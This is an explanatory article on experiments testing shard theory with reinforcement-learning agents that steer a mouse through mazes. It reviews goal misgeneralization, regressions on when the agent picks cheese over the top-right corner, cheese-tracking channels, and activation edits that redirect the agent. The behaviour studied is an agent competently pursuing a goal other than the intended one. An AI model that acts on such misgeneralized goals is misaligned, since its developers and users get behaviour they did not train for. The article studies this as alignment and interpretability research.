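# Experimental tests of shard theory in maze-solving and game-playing agents

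## What does shard theory claim, and why test it on a mouse in a maze?

Shard theory is a hypothesis about the goals a system ends up with after reinforcement learning, the kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. It proposes that training builds up several influences on the system's decisions, called shards, rather than one fixed objective. Each shard is active in some situations and not in others. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, set out the idea in 2022 in *The shard theory of human values*, which was mainly about people.

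In the best-known test of the theory, a team led by Turner in 2023 examined the inner workings of a neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the same unchanged network steers the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top right in others. A shard theorist would hope to find roughly this, but several less interesting explanations could also produce it, so the details of the set-up matter a good deal.

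### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action and sometimes receives a reward, which is just a number. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

The agent here is a policy network, a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. One run of the network, from observation to action probabilities, is called a forward pass. The intermediate numbers the network computes during a forward pass are called its activations.

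The maze networks learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains two outputs. The policy head gives the action probabilities, and the value head gives a single number that estimates future reward. After a stretch of play, PPO compares the outcome of each action with the value head's estimate. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than estimated and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. PPO also limits each update. In this training, once an action's probability had moved 20% in the favoured direction, moving it further did not improve the training objective. Later rewards count slightly less, because PPO multiplies them by 0.999 for every step of delay, so a reward of 10 that takes 50 steps to reach counts as about 9.5.

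Only this algorithm uses the reward. The network's only input is a picture of the maze, which doesn't include the reward. Turner starts from this point in his other 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and that this is no reason to assume a trained agent pursues reward.

### Five claims and two rivals

The fullest write-up of the maze work for a general audience is a forum post by Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. One reader liked it but could not see what it had to do with shard theory. Turner replied with a list of claims:

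1. An agent will have several goals, and each comes into play in certain contexts.
2. Past reinforcement tells us which goal will come into play. The thing to ask is which earlier rewarded situations the present one resembles.
3. Each goal consists of smaller circuits, or "subshards", which an experimenter can activate or alter separately.
4. It pays to think of agents as having several contextual goals, and it pays less to think of them as optimizing a fixed objective.
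5. The training schedule allows us to predict which goals an agent will form.

Some of these claims are much easier to refute than others. A network that always went to the cheese, or always to the corner, would have counted against the first. The second gives the most specific prediction about the maze. All the reward in training came from cheese near the top right, usually after a short final approach, so cheese near the corner should attract the mouse more strongly than cheese far from it. Before the project began, Turner proposed a related behavioural experiment to check whether the straight-line distance to the cheese matters after controlling for the distance the mouse has to walk. The fourth claim is about usefulness, and it's hard to see what single experiment could refute it. The fifth is the most ambitious, and one trained network provides very little evidence about it, though a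 family of networks with different training schedules can provide more.

This list states the theory, but Turner wrote it after the results were known, so it should not count as a record of predictions.

Turner uses "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean a part of the computation in a forward pass that draws the agent towards some region of the maze, where the region depends on the cheese's location when cheese is present. Nothing in the list requires a "goal" to be anything like a wish. The theory is therefore partly a claim about circuitry, which researchers can check by examining the network's internals.

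One of the theory's two natural rivals is that the network has learned a single objective, possibly the wrong one, and plans its route to achieve it. Before he published any findings, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to split their credence among a single objective that the network plans over, several goals that depend on context, and something weirder than either.

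A single objective is harder to rule out than it may look, because one objective can put value on two things. Suppose the agent assigns a fixed value to the cheese and another fixed value to the corner, and discounts both for delay as PPO does. It should then go for the cheese whenever

cheese value × 0.999^(steps to cheese) > corner value × 0.999^(steps to corner).

A fixed-value agent could visit the cheese in one maze and the corner in another without having any shards. But the formula includes only walking distances, and Grietzer and Turner (2023) use this in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* to distinguish the fixed-value account from shard theory. If two mazes have the same walking distances, a fixed-value agent should make the same choice in both, however different they look on the screen. If straight-line distance also matters, this simple fixed-value account is wrong,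 though a more complicated objective could still explain the behaviour.

The second rival view is that training produces a reward maximizer. Training selects policies for the reward they collect, and the network's built-in biases only break ties between policies that collect the same amount. Such a network should go to the cheese wherever it is, since training rewarded only reaching the cheese. Turner argued that the maze network contradicts this view, and a commenter doubted that anyone holds such a strong version of it.

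### The maze and its fifteen networks

The networks came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which addressed a different question. The researchers wanted clean examples of what they call goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. They distinguish this from a loss of ability. A mouse that walks an efficient route to the wrong place can still solve mazes, unlike one that gets stuck against a wall.

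Langosco and colleagues also gave the distinction a formal test. It compares how probable the agent's path in the new environment is if the agent is seeking some goal with how probable it is if the agent is a "device", a rule that maps observations to actions with no goal behind it. If the agent earns little reward and goal-seeking explains its path better, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. In a toy grid, they simulated a policy that walks to where the goal used to be, and the test classed it as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For a policy that had memorized one route and otherwise moved at random, the probability was 0.07. In the verbal definition that accompanies the test, the agent appears to optimize one other reward function, and shard theorists would object to the assumption that there is only one.

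The maze experiment used a game adapted from Procgen, a suite of video games that generate a fresh level for each episode. The original game puts the cheese on a random square. Langosco and colleagues instead trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, and it learned to walk there. When they later placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and still walked to the corner. This is easy to explain, since going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned exactly the same reward throughout training.

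They then loosened the rule by training a series of networks, with *n* running from 1 to 15, and placing the cheese for network *n* on a random open square among the top-right *n* × *n* squares. This makes the experiment more interesting for shard theory, because walking to the corner no longer guarantees a reward when *n* is above 1. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the academic paper from Turner's team, focuses on the network with *n* = 5, and most later work on "the maze agent" refers to that network.

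All fifteen networks were otherwise trained the same way, each for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Its only reward is +10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares.

Maze sizes run from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25, with solid wall padding out the smaller ones. The share of a maze that the training region covers therefore depends on the maze's size. A 5 × 5 region covers all of a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 maze but only 4% of the largest grid. So the network with *n* = 5 trained with cheese in every part of the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 mazes, but not of the larger ones.

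At every step the network receives a 64 × 64 colour image of the entire maze. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and produces a stack of grids, called channels, each laid out roughly like the original image. The 15 layers are arranged in three blocks of five, following a design known as IMPALA. Each block starts with a convolution and a pooling step that shrinks the grids, followed by two "residual" units, each of which applies two convolutions and adds the result to its input. About halfway through the network, the maze image has become 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Up to that point, each layer moves information only a short distance across the image, so the activations in one corner of a channel mostly reflect that corner of the maze. Fully connected layers combine information from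 the whole image only at the end, for the policy head and the value head.

The network has no memory because Langosco and colleagues left out the recurrent parts of the IMPALA design. Its action probabilities depend only on the current picture, so a researcher can find its whole policy for a maze by putting the mouse on each open square and running one forward pass per square.

That partly explains the choice of a mouse. Mini and colleagues picked this network because it misgeneralizes, because it is too large for anyone to understand at a glance, and because its behaviour amounts to trade-offs between places that are easy to draw. The mouse is also useful for testing shard theory in particular. The theory ties present goals to past reinforcement, and the rule that generated all the mouse's rewards can be stated in one sentence, whereas nobody has a full record of the rewards that shaped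 a person.

### Decision squares and success rates

Most mazes with the cheese in a random place contain a point where the mouse has to commit itself. Here is a small made-up one, with # for walls, M for the mouse's starting square, C for the cheese and T for the top-right square:

```
. # . . . . T
. # . # # # .
. # . . . # .
. # . # # # #
. . D . . . .
. # # # . # .
M . . # C # .
```

The routes to the cheese (C) and the top-right corner (T) share their first four steps, two up and two right, and then split at D, which is called the decision square. From D, the corner is eight steps away, starting upwards, and the cheese is four steps away, starting to the right. Some mazes have no decision square. For example, if the cheese were one square to the left of T, a mouse heading for the corner would reach the cheese on the way, and we couldn't tell from the outcome where it was heading.

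The choice in the drawing is also unlike those in training. For the network with *n* = 5, the training region in this maze leaves out the two leftmost columns and the two bottom rows, so the cheese could never have been at C. It could have been at the end of the short dead end in the third row from the top, which would have put the decision square two squares above D and the cheese only two steps from it. Grietzer and Turner note that training choices were almost all of this sort, with the decision square inside the 5 × 5 region. Training therefore rewarded moves towards cheese that was close to both the mouse and the corner, and did little to determine what the network should do when only one of those conditions held.

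A fixed-value agent would find the drawn maze nearly trivial. Four steps of delay reduce a value by 0.4% and eight steps by 0.8%, so the agent takes the cheese unless it values the corner at least 0.4% more. With such mild discounting, walking distance hardly matters in a small maze, and the agent would do much the same thing in all of them. A network that keeps switching between mazes of this size must be discounting more steeply than its training did, or taking something else into account. (Nothing forces a trained network to discount at the training rate, so the first possibility is a live one.)

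Mini and colleagues found that the networks with *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares at all. Langosco and colleagues found that success with randomly placed cheese rises as the training region grows, but that the networks keep using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region is quite large. They called this somewhat surprising, which is reasonable because a mouse that only heads for the corner would fail in many training episodes once *n* is larger than 1.

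For *n* = 5, Turner and colleagues first reported that the mouse got the cheese in 69.1% of mazes. For the paper, Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region, the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes. In the other 1,500 or so, it sometimes went to the corner and sometimes ended up at neither place. When the cheese is in the training region, the mouse always gets it.

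Most of the research concerns the *n* = 5 network, which goes to the cheese in the clear majority of cases where it has to choose between the cheese and the corner, including many where the cheese is somewhere it never appeared during training. The usual description of this network as one that "learned to go to the corner" is therefore wrong, though it fits the *n* = 1 network.

The misses probably don't come from too little training or too small a network. By the end of training, the network reached the cheese in nearly every training episode. In the discussion below the statistics post, Turner added that Langosco and colleagues had also trained a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer, and that it too learned to get the cheese every time. This suggests that the full-sized network had more capacity than it needed. Ulisse Mini trained networks of the same design from scratch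 and saw similar behaviour.

The network with *n* = 15 is the strongest challenge to the idea that wider training removes the problem. A 15 × 15 region covers many mazes entirely, so this network had seen cheese almost everywhere. One commenter guessed that it would succeed more than 95% of the time. Turner called that a nice prediction, but he had found a few recordings in which the mouse never went to the cheese. As far as he could remember, it went up and to the right instead.

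## When does the mouse choose the cheese over the corner?

When a maze forces a choice, the *n* = 5 network is more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese is near the top-right corner and if the walk to it from the decision square is short. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese may also matter. Turner proposed testing for this effect before the project began, but it has the weakest evidence of the three.

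### Eleven measures of closeness

The researchers started by watching recordings of the mouse. Their impression was that it goes for cheese that is close to it, and that it helps if the mouse or the cheese is close to the top right. But "close" could refer to a straight line or to a walk, and "the top right" could be a single square or the whole 5 × 5 training region. Grietzer and Turner therefore tried all the combinations, using five pairs of places:

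- the cheese and the decision square
- the cheese and the top-right square
- the cheese and the top-right 5 × 5 region
- the decision square and the top-right square
- the decision square and the top-right 5 × 5 region

For each pair, they measured the straight-line distance and the number of steps, which makes ten features. The eleventh was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the full 25 × 25 grid, which they included because a network could compute it very easily. The network can get the cheese's position directly from the image, but it has to compute the location of the top-right square, which varies with the size of the maze.

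The data consist of one recorded run in each of the 5,239 mazes left after the exclusions. Always guessing "cheese" is right in 71.4% of them, so a useful feature has to do better than that.

### Predicting the outcome from one feature

Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It computes a score for each maze, known as a logit, by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding everything up:

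logit = intercept + coefficient₁ × feature₁ + coefficient₂ × feature₂ + …

It then turns the logit into a probability:

probability of reaching the cheese = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)).

A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and higher logits correspond to higher probabilities. Fitting the regression means finding the intercept and coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A negative coefficient on a distance means that the mouse gets the cheese less often when that distance is large. The researchers also used an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the coefficients and pushes those of nearly useless features to zero.

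They fitted each regression on a random 80% of the mazes, measured its accuracy on the other 20%, and averaged over many such splits. These are the results for each feature alone:

| Feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to top-right 5 × 5 region | 77.5% |
| Straight line, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% |
| Straight line, cheese to decision square | 76.1% |
| Steps, cheese to decision square | 75.4% |
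| Steps, cheese to top-right 5 × 5 region | 73.5% |
| Steps, cheese to top-right square | 73.2% |
| *Always guessing "cheese"* | *71.4%* |
| Cheese's distance from the grid's bottom-left corner | 71.3% |
| Straight line, decision square to top-right square | 71.2% |
| Steps, decision square to top-right square | 70.9% |
| Steps, decision square to top-right 5 × 5 region | 70.8% |
| Straight line, decision square to top-right 5 × 5 region | 70.8% |

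All six features that beat the baseline involve the distance from the cheese to something else and have negative coefficients. The distance from the decision square to the top right has no predictive value on its own.

I wouldn't be quick to call the other five features irrelevant, though, because accuracy is a blunt measure.

A feature that lowers the chance of reaching the cheese from 90% to 60% matters a great deal, but it doesn't improve prediction accuracy because the best guess is "cheese" in both cases.

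### From four features to three

The first forum post contained an earlier version of this analysis, with numbers that are easy to confuse with the later ones. Turner and colleagues fitted all eleven features on 8,000 mazes and tested the predictions on 2,000 more. They then left out one feature at a time and kept the four whose removal hurt accuracy. A regression on those four was right in 83.3% of mazes, against a baseline of 69.1%.

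Three of the four coefficients were negative, as the team expected: −2.786 for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, −1.084 for the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and −0.623 for the straight-line distance between those two squares. The fourth, for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 region, was +1.326. This puzzled the team because it meant the mouse was more likely to get the cheese when it made its choice farther from the corner, in a situation less like those in training.

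Dan Braun, a reader of the post, warned that the coefficients of correlated features are unreliable and that even their signs can mislead. Grietzer and Turner redid the analysis with a stricter rule. A feature now had to beat the baseline by itself, and its coefficient had to keep the same sign when other features joined the regression. Three features passed, and Mini and colleagues used the same three in the academic paper:

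| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to top-right square | −1.405 |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | −0.577 |
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | −0.516 |
| Intercept | 1.355 |

This regression predicts the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for the baseline. Even a perfect description of the network would sometimes mispredict a run, because the game draws each move at random from the network's action probabilities.

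### What the coefficients mean

If all three features are zero, the logit is 1.355 and the probability of reaching the cheese is about 80%. Adding one unit to the distance between the cheese and the corner lowers the logit to 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05 and the probability to about 49%.

The published tables don't give the unit of distance, but it can't be one maze square. In the small maze drawn earlier, the cheese is 6.3 squares from the corner in a straight line. From the decision square, it is 4 steps along the path and 2.8 squares in a straight line. If the unit were one square, these distances would give a logit of about −11.3, or a 1 in 80,000 chance of reaching the cheese, but the real network reaches it in most mazes, including much larger ones.

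The researchers almost certainly standardized the features by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. Zero therefore represents the average maze, and one unit is one standard deviation. A rough calculation is consistent with standardization. Standardized features with these coefficients would give logits with a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the logits are roughly bell-shaped, the average predicted probability is about 71%, which matches the observed success rate.

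On this reading, the mouse has an 80% chance of getting the cheese in an average maze. The chance rises to 94% if the cheese is one standard deviation closer to the corner, and falls to 49% if it is one standard deviation farther away. One extra standard deviation of steps from the decision square lowers the chance to 69%, and one of straight-line distance lowers it to 70%. But these two distances usually grow together, and when both do, the chance drops to 57%. So distance from the decision square matters more than either of its coefficients suggests. (Mini and colleagues caution that the sizes of the coefficients are unreliable, and rest their case on the signs and their stability.)

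### Correlated distances

Cheese that is a long walk from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line. The correlation between the two distances across the mazes is 0.886. Few mazes therefore show the effect of changing one distance while the other stays the same, and the regression can shift weight between them without fitting the data much worse.

The variance inflation factor measures how much a feature's correlation with the other features increases the variance of its estimated coefficient. It equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variation that the other features predict. A correlation of 0.886 gives an R² of 0.785 and a factor of about 4.65, and Grietzer and Turner found 4.64 and 4.66 for the two distances. They treat anything above 4 as a warning sign. A factor of 4.65 makes the uncertainty in a coefficient about 2.2 times as large as it would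 be without the correlation. The distance from the cheese to the corner has a factor of only 1.05, so correlation adds little uncertainty to its coefficient.

The regression on all six individually useful features is slightly more accurate, at 84.1%, but its coefficients are much less reliable. The straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the top-right region are nearly the same feature, and both have variance inflation factors of about 108. Their coefficients are −2.522 and +0.282, although both are negative when each feature is used alone. The coefficient for the number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square also changes sign, to +1.142.

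In this regression, the coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is −0.523 in the forum post and +0.523 in the paper. The paper probably lost a minus sign, because its text lists this feature among the three whose coefficients never changed sign in 2,000 fits, and the coefficient is negative when the feature is used alone.

The paper and the post also differ on a robustness check that used 200 random subsets of the features. None of the three chosen features changed sign in the paper, but the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner did so a few times in the post. That isn't very worrying, since a subset that contains two nearly identical features can easily give one of them the wrong sign.

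The rule against sign changes has a drawback, however. Since the mazes have no loops, the walk from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square. In the maze drawn earlier, it takes 4 + 8 = 12 steps. If a regression already includes the steps from the decision square to the cheese, the cheese-to-corner walk adds only the steps from the decision square to the corner. A positive coefficient then means the mouse takes the cheese more often when the corner is farther away. This makes sense if the corner competes with the cheese and attracts the mouse less from a distance, and it could explain the puzzling +1.326 in the first post.

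Two further regressions fit this reading. Adding the number of steps from the cheese to the corner to the three chosen features gives it a coefficient of +1.099 and raises accuracy to 84.1%. When the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 region is also added, that distance gets a coefficient of +1.239, the coefficient on the steps falls to 0.038, and accuracy rises only to 84.5%. This pattern would be expected if the two features measured the same thing. Grietzer and Turner saw no intuitive mechanism behind these features and argued against interpreting them, partly because their gains in accuracy were not additive. They may be right, but rejecting features on that basis would also exclude a real influence that other features mask.

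### The weak evidence for straight-line distance

To see how much each feature contributes, Grietzer and Turner removed them from the three-feature regression:

| Features in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
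| Only straight line from cheese to corner | 77.3% |

The regression includes both the step distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Removing both lowers its accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while removing just one lowers it by at most 0.7 points, or seven of the about 1,050 mazes in each test set. So the mouse's choice clearly depends on how far away the cheese is, but the regression gives little evidence about which of the two distances matters.

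When Grietzer and Turner repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not make the predictions any less accurate. This surprised them, because their other qualitative results held up. They suspected that the effect would be clearer in the network's outputs around the decision square than in whether the mouse eventually got the cheese, but collecting those data would have taken much more work. They were very confident about the other two features and described the evidence for this one as weak but suggestive. Turner also said that he should not have made this feature's effect a headline result of the first post.

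In the main text, Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, which is a stronger claim than the statistics support. They are more cautious about this feature in the appendix, but they report that the conclusions held on a second dataset without mentioning this feature's failure on it. The stronger wording matters because an effect of straight-line distance is the result that would count against the simple fixed-value account.

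### Editing the mazes by hand

Randomly generated mazes differ in many ways at once, so the regressions can only show correlations. Mini and colleagues came closer to an experiment by redrawing the walls of some mazes by hand. Lengthening the walk from the decision square to the cheese, while keeping the straight-line distances the same, reliably made the network less likely to head for the cheese. The drop is large in the example they print.

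For these edits, the researchers looked at the probability of the first move towards the cheese from the decision square. The final outcome would also depend on the length of the walk, because a mouse that moves partly at random has more chances to go astray on a longer one. If it made the right move 98% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would complete a 4-step walk 92% of the time and a 20-step walk only 67% of the time, even if it was equally drawn to the cheese in both cases. The real mouse can turn back, so the distortion is smaller, but the regressions don't correct for it.

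Edits that changed the distance between the cheese and the corner also had the expected effect. Turner and colleagues describe one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour on its way to the top right to get the cheese, and another where it doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese near the starting square. The ignored cheese is closer to the mouse, both by path and in a straight line, but much farther from the corner.

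Changing only the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is harder, because the walking distance to the cheese has to stay the same and moving the cheese tends to change its distance from the corner too. The team made few such edits and found the mixed results hard to interpret.

Grietzer and Turner call their experience with these edits extensive but not rigorous, and they report no success rates across a fixed set of edited mazes. Even so, the edits are good evidence that the length of the walk affects the choice, because they change it while holding the closest competing variable fixed. They give much weaker evidence for an effect of straight-line distance, where the regression results most need support.

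### The other networks

Mini and colleagues also fitted the three-feature regression to the networks with *n* = 3 to 15, leaving out the two that ignore cheese far from the corner.

| *n* | Straight line, cheese to corner | Steps, decision square to cheese | Straight line, decision square to cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
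| 6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
| 11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
| 12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | 0.150 |
| 15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

The number of steps to the cheese and the distance from the cheese to the corner have negative coefficients in all thirteen networks. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has a negative coefficient in nine networks, a coefficient of zero in three, and a positive coefficient in the *n* = 14 network. Its effect is largest in the *n* = 5 network, which the team studied most closely, so the results from that network may exaggerate how much straight-line distance matters in general.

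Each of these regressions used only about 550 mazes, and the *n* = 5 row shows how unreliable the individual coefficients are. In the main analysis of the same network, the coefficients for steps and straight-line distance to the cheese were −0.577 and −0.516. Here they are −0.348 and −0.745, which reverses their order, although both pairs add up to −1.093. The data give a much better estimate of the two distances' combined effect than of how much each contributes.

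A shard theorist might also expect the distance from the cheese to the corner to matter less in networks that trained with cheese farther from the corner. The table shows no clear decline as the training region grows, with coefficients of −1.935 for *n* = 3 and −1.726 for *n* = 15, though samples of this size could hide a modest trend.

### Mazes where the mouse reaches neither target

The discussion so far has treated the choice as one between the cheese and the corner. The team at first did the same, expecting the network to have a cheese goal and a top-right goal and dismissing any other behavior as an exception. Shortly before publishing the first post, they decided this was a mistake. In the maze they used most often as an example, the mouse settles on the right-hand side, far below the top-right 5 × 5 region. They found several other mazes where it also fails to reach the top right.

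Turner and colleagues still thought the network had some kind of top-right goal, since the mouse often went there, especially when no cheese was nearby. But they concluded that the network's goals were more complex than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right".

The regressions sort runs only by whether the mouse reached the cheese, so a mouse that walks to the corner counts the same as one that stops halfway up the right-hand side. The roughly 1,500 failures in the main sample include both, and the published statistics don't separate them. The three features therefore help predict whether the mouse will get the cheese, but not where it will go if it doesn't.

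## Which parts of the network track the cheese, and can they redirect the mouse?

About halfway through the *n* = 5 network, 11 of the 128 channels track the cheese's location. Changing a single number in one of these channels often sends the mouse to a target square, especially one near the route to the top-right corner. Real cheese on the target square attracts the mouse more strongly than any of these edits.

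The regressions relate a maze's layout to the mouse's behavior, but many different networks could produce the same relationship. Changing a few activations while keeping the maze the same shows more directly what those activations do.

### Finding the eleven channels

The team looked at the layer just after the first residual unit of the network's second block. Each activation in a channel's 16 × 16 grid corresponds to a patch of the maze about one and a half squares wide. Cheese in the top-left corner of the picture can affect only 25 of a channel's 256 activations, and cheese in the middle can affect 100.

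Peli Grietzer found channel 55 while going through the channels that changed when the team removed the cheese from a maze. Turner and colleagues describe its values as about 0.6 where the cheese is and about −0.2 elsewhere. When Grietzer set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse's pursuit of cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and he noticed no other change in its behaviour. This suggests that channel 55 contributes to cheese-seeking, but that most of the behaviour remains without it.

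Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels, using a maze editor that let them move the cheese and watch the activations update. In eleven channels (7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113), a patch of positive values visibly followed the cheese. They had no numerical criterion, so they could have missed channels that track the cheese less visibly. The channels they picked may also be unusually influential.

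### Swapping in activations from another maze

Zeroing a channel shows whether the network uses it, but not what information the network gets from it. The team therefore used resampling, a technique from *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research. Redwood Research argued that zeroing an activation, or setting it to its average, tests a slightly different model from the one we want to understand. Resampling replaces the activation with one from another input, which has all the usual properties but carries no information about the current input.

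The maze team kept one piece of information intact, the position of the cheese:

1. Take a maze A, and generate a maze B that has different walls but has its cheese in the same place in the picture.
2. Run the network on B and store the activations of the eleven channels, which come to 2,816 numbers.
3. Run the network on A, but replace the eleven channels with the stored ones when the forward pass reaches this layer. The other 117 channels keep their values from A.
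4. Finish the forward pass and compare the action probabilities with the original ones for A.
5. Do the same with a maze C that has its cheese somewhere else.

If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from B should make no difference, and activations from C should push the mouse towards where the cheese is in C.

Mini and colleagues tried this in 200 mazes and checked whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% means the channels also carry other information that affects the choice, as the researchers acknowledge.

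The 40% is harder to judge, because even a perfect set of cheese channels wouldn't give 100%. In some mazes the mouse heads for the corner wherever the cheese is, and in others the old and new cheese positions lie in the same direction from the decision square. The other 117 channels may also contain some information about where the real cheese is. The paper doesn't report how often the top action changes when the cheese itself moves from its place in A to its place in C, so the 40% could be most of the possible effect or only half of it.

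In the paper's example mazes, activations from a maze with cheese near the top right sent the mouse to the corresponding place. Activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right usually sent it to the top right instead. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since the mouse often ignores real cheese in the bottom right too.

### Why the averages look weaker

An earlier version of the experiment used 30 mazes. The researchers measured how much probability the replacement moved from some actions to others, averaged over every open square in each maze. For example, a shift from 70% "right" and 30% "up" to 60% and 40% counted as a 10% change. For comparison, they did the same with eleven randomly chosen channels from the remaining 117.

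| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

All four numbers are small, partly because most squares in a maze are corridors where the mouse has little to decide. In the largest mazes, which have 337 open squares, the average would be only 0.3% even if replacing the activations completely reversed the choice at the decision square and changed nothing else. In a 13 × 13 maze, which has 97 open squares, the average would be about 1%. A commenter on the first post raised this problem and suggested comparing where the mouse would end up in the long run. The later test at decision squares avoids the problem more simply.

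But dilution doesn't explain the first column. If the cheese-tracking channels carried only the position of the cheese, replacing their activations with those from a maze with the same cheese position should have changed almost nothing. Instead, this swap changed more than replacing random channels did. This is why Turner found the results a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true.

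He and his colleagues suspected that this came from how they had selected the channels. Channels chosen for a vivid pattern may affect behaviour more in general, so that any disturbance to them has a larger effect. To check, they compared channel 55 with a randomly chosen channel, 52. Replacing channel 52 changed the probabilities by 0.06% wherever the cheese was, whereas replacing channel 55 changed them by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it in a random place. This fits their suspicion, but a comparison with only one other channel is weak evidence.

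Comparing the numbers within each row avoids much of the selection problem. For the cheese-tracking channels, the change is 43% larger when the cheese position is random, while for the random channels it is slightly smaller. So the eleven channels do differ from the rest in how much the cheese's position matters. But most of the disturbance across the maze (0.88% out of 1.26%, or 70%) occurs even when the cheese position matches. At decision squares, the corresponding proportion is only 11 out of 40. I think the eleven channels influence the choice between cheese and corner mainly through the cheese's position, and also carry other information that has many small effects elsewhere.

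### Setting one activation to +5.5

Turner had a hunch that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse, but in his eagerness to try it he didn't write down a prediction first. In the procedure, called retargeting, the experimenter chooses a target square, finds the matching position in the channel's 16 × 16 grid, and sets that one activation to +5.5 in every forward pass. The other 32,767 activations at that layer keep their values, and the real cheese stays in the input image.

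The mouse often walks to the target and ignores the cheese. It also sometimes ignores the target, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The edit works in other mazes even though Mini and colleagues chose the value of +5.5 by hand on a single maze.

Turner and colleagues also tested whether the negative values in channel 55 matter. They set the whole channel to −0.2 except for +5.6 at the target. This redirected the mouse about as well as the single edit and made it slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because it erased the positive values there. The positive patch therefore seems to be the useful signal, while the pattern of negative values around it seems to matter little.

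Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55. Editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Mini also used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output, and found signs that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. Grietzer interpreted these results to mean that each channel feeds a slightly different computation, which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

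This bears on shard theory's claim that a goal consists of smaller circuits which an experimenter can alter separately. The result could easily have been different. If the network had used the cheese's position to work out where the top right was, an edit that made channel 55 disagree with the other ten could have ruined the mouse's ability to navigate. Instead, the mouse still walked competently, often to the new target. The evidence that different channels work under different conditions is weaker, because it comes mainly from watching a few edited mazes. (Whether channel 55 is part of a motive or just a belief about where the cheese is remains a separate dispute.)

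### Is +5.5 too large to be informative?

An activation of +5.5 is about nine times channel 55's normal value at the cheese. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common kinds of edit often push a network outside its normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. The mouse might then reach the target through a mechanism unrelated to how it normally finds cheese.

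Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by planting extra pathways in language models. These were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, but many edits produced the expected answer through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, though, successful edits almost never relied on individual units being outside their normal range. So the problem is real but far from universal. The maze team didn't run a comparable check.

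This objection applies less to resampling, because every replacement value comes from an ordinary forward pass. But eleven channels from one maze and 117 from another can still form a combination that no single maze would produce. Grant and colleagues prove a simple version of this point, showing that mixing the coordinates of two normal states can give a state outside the normal range, even when each coordinate is normal by itself.

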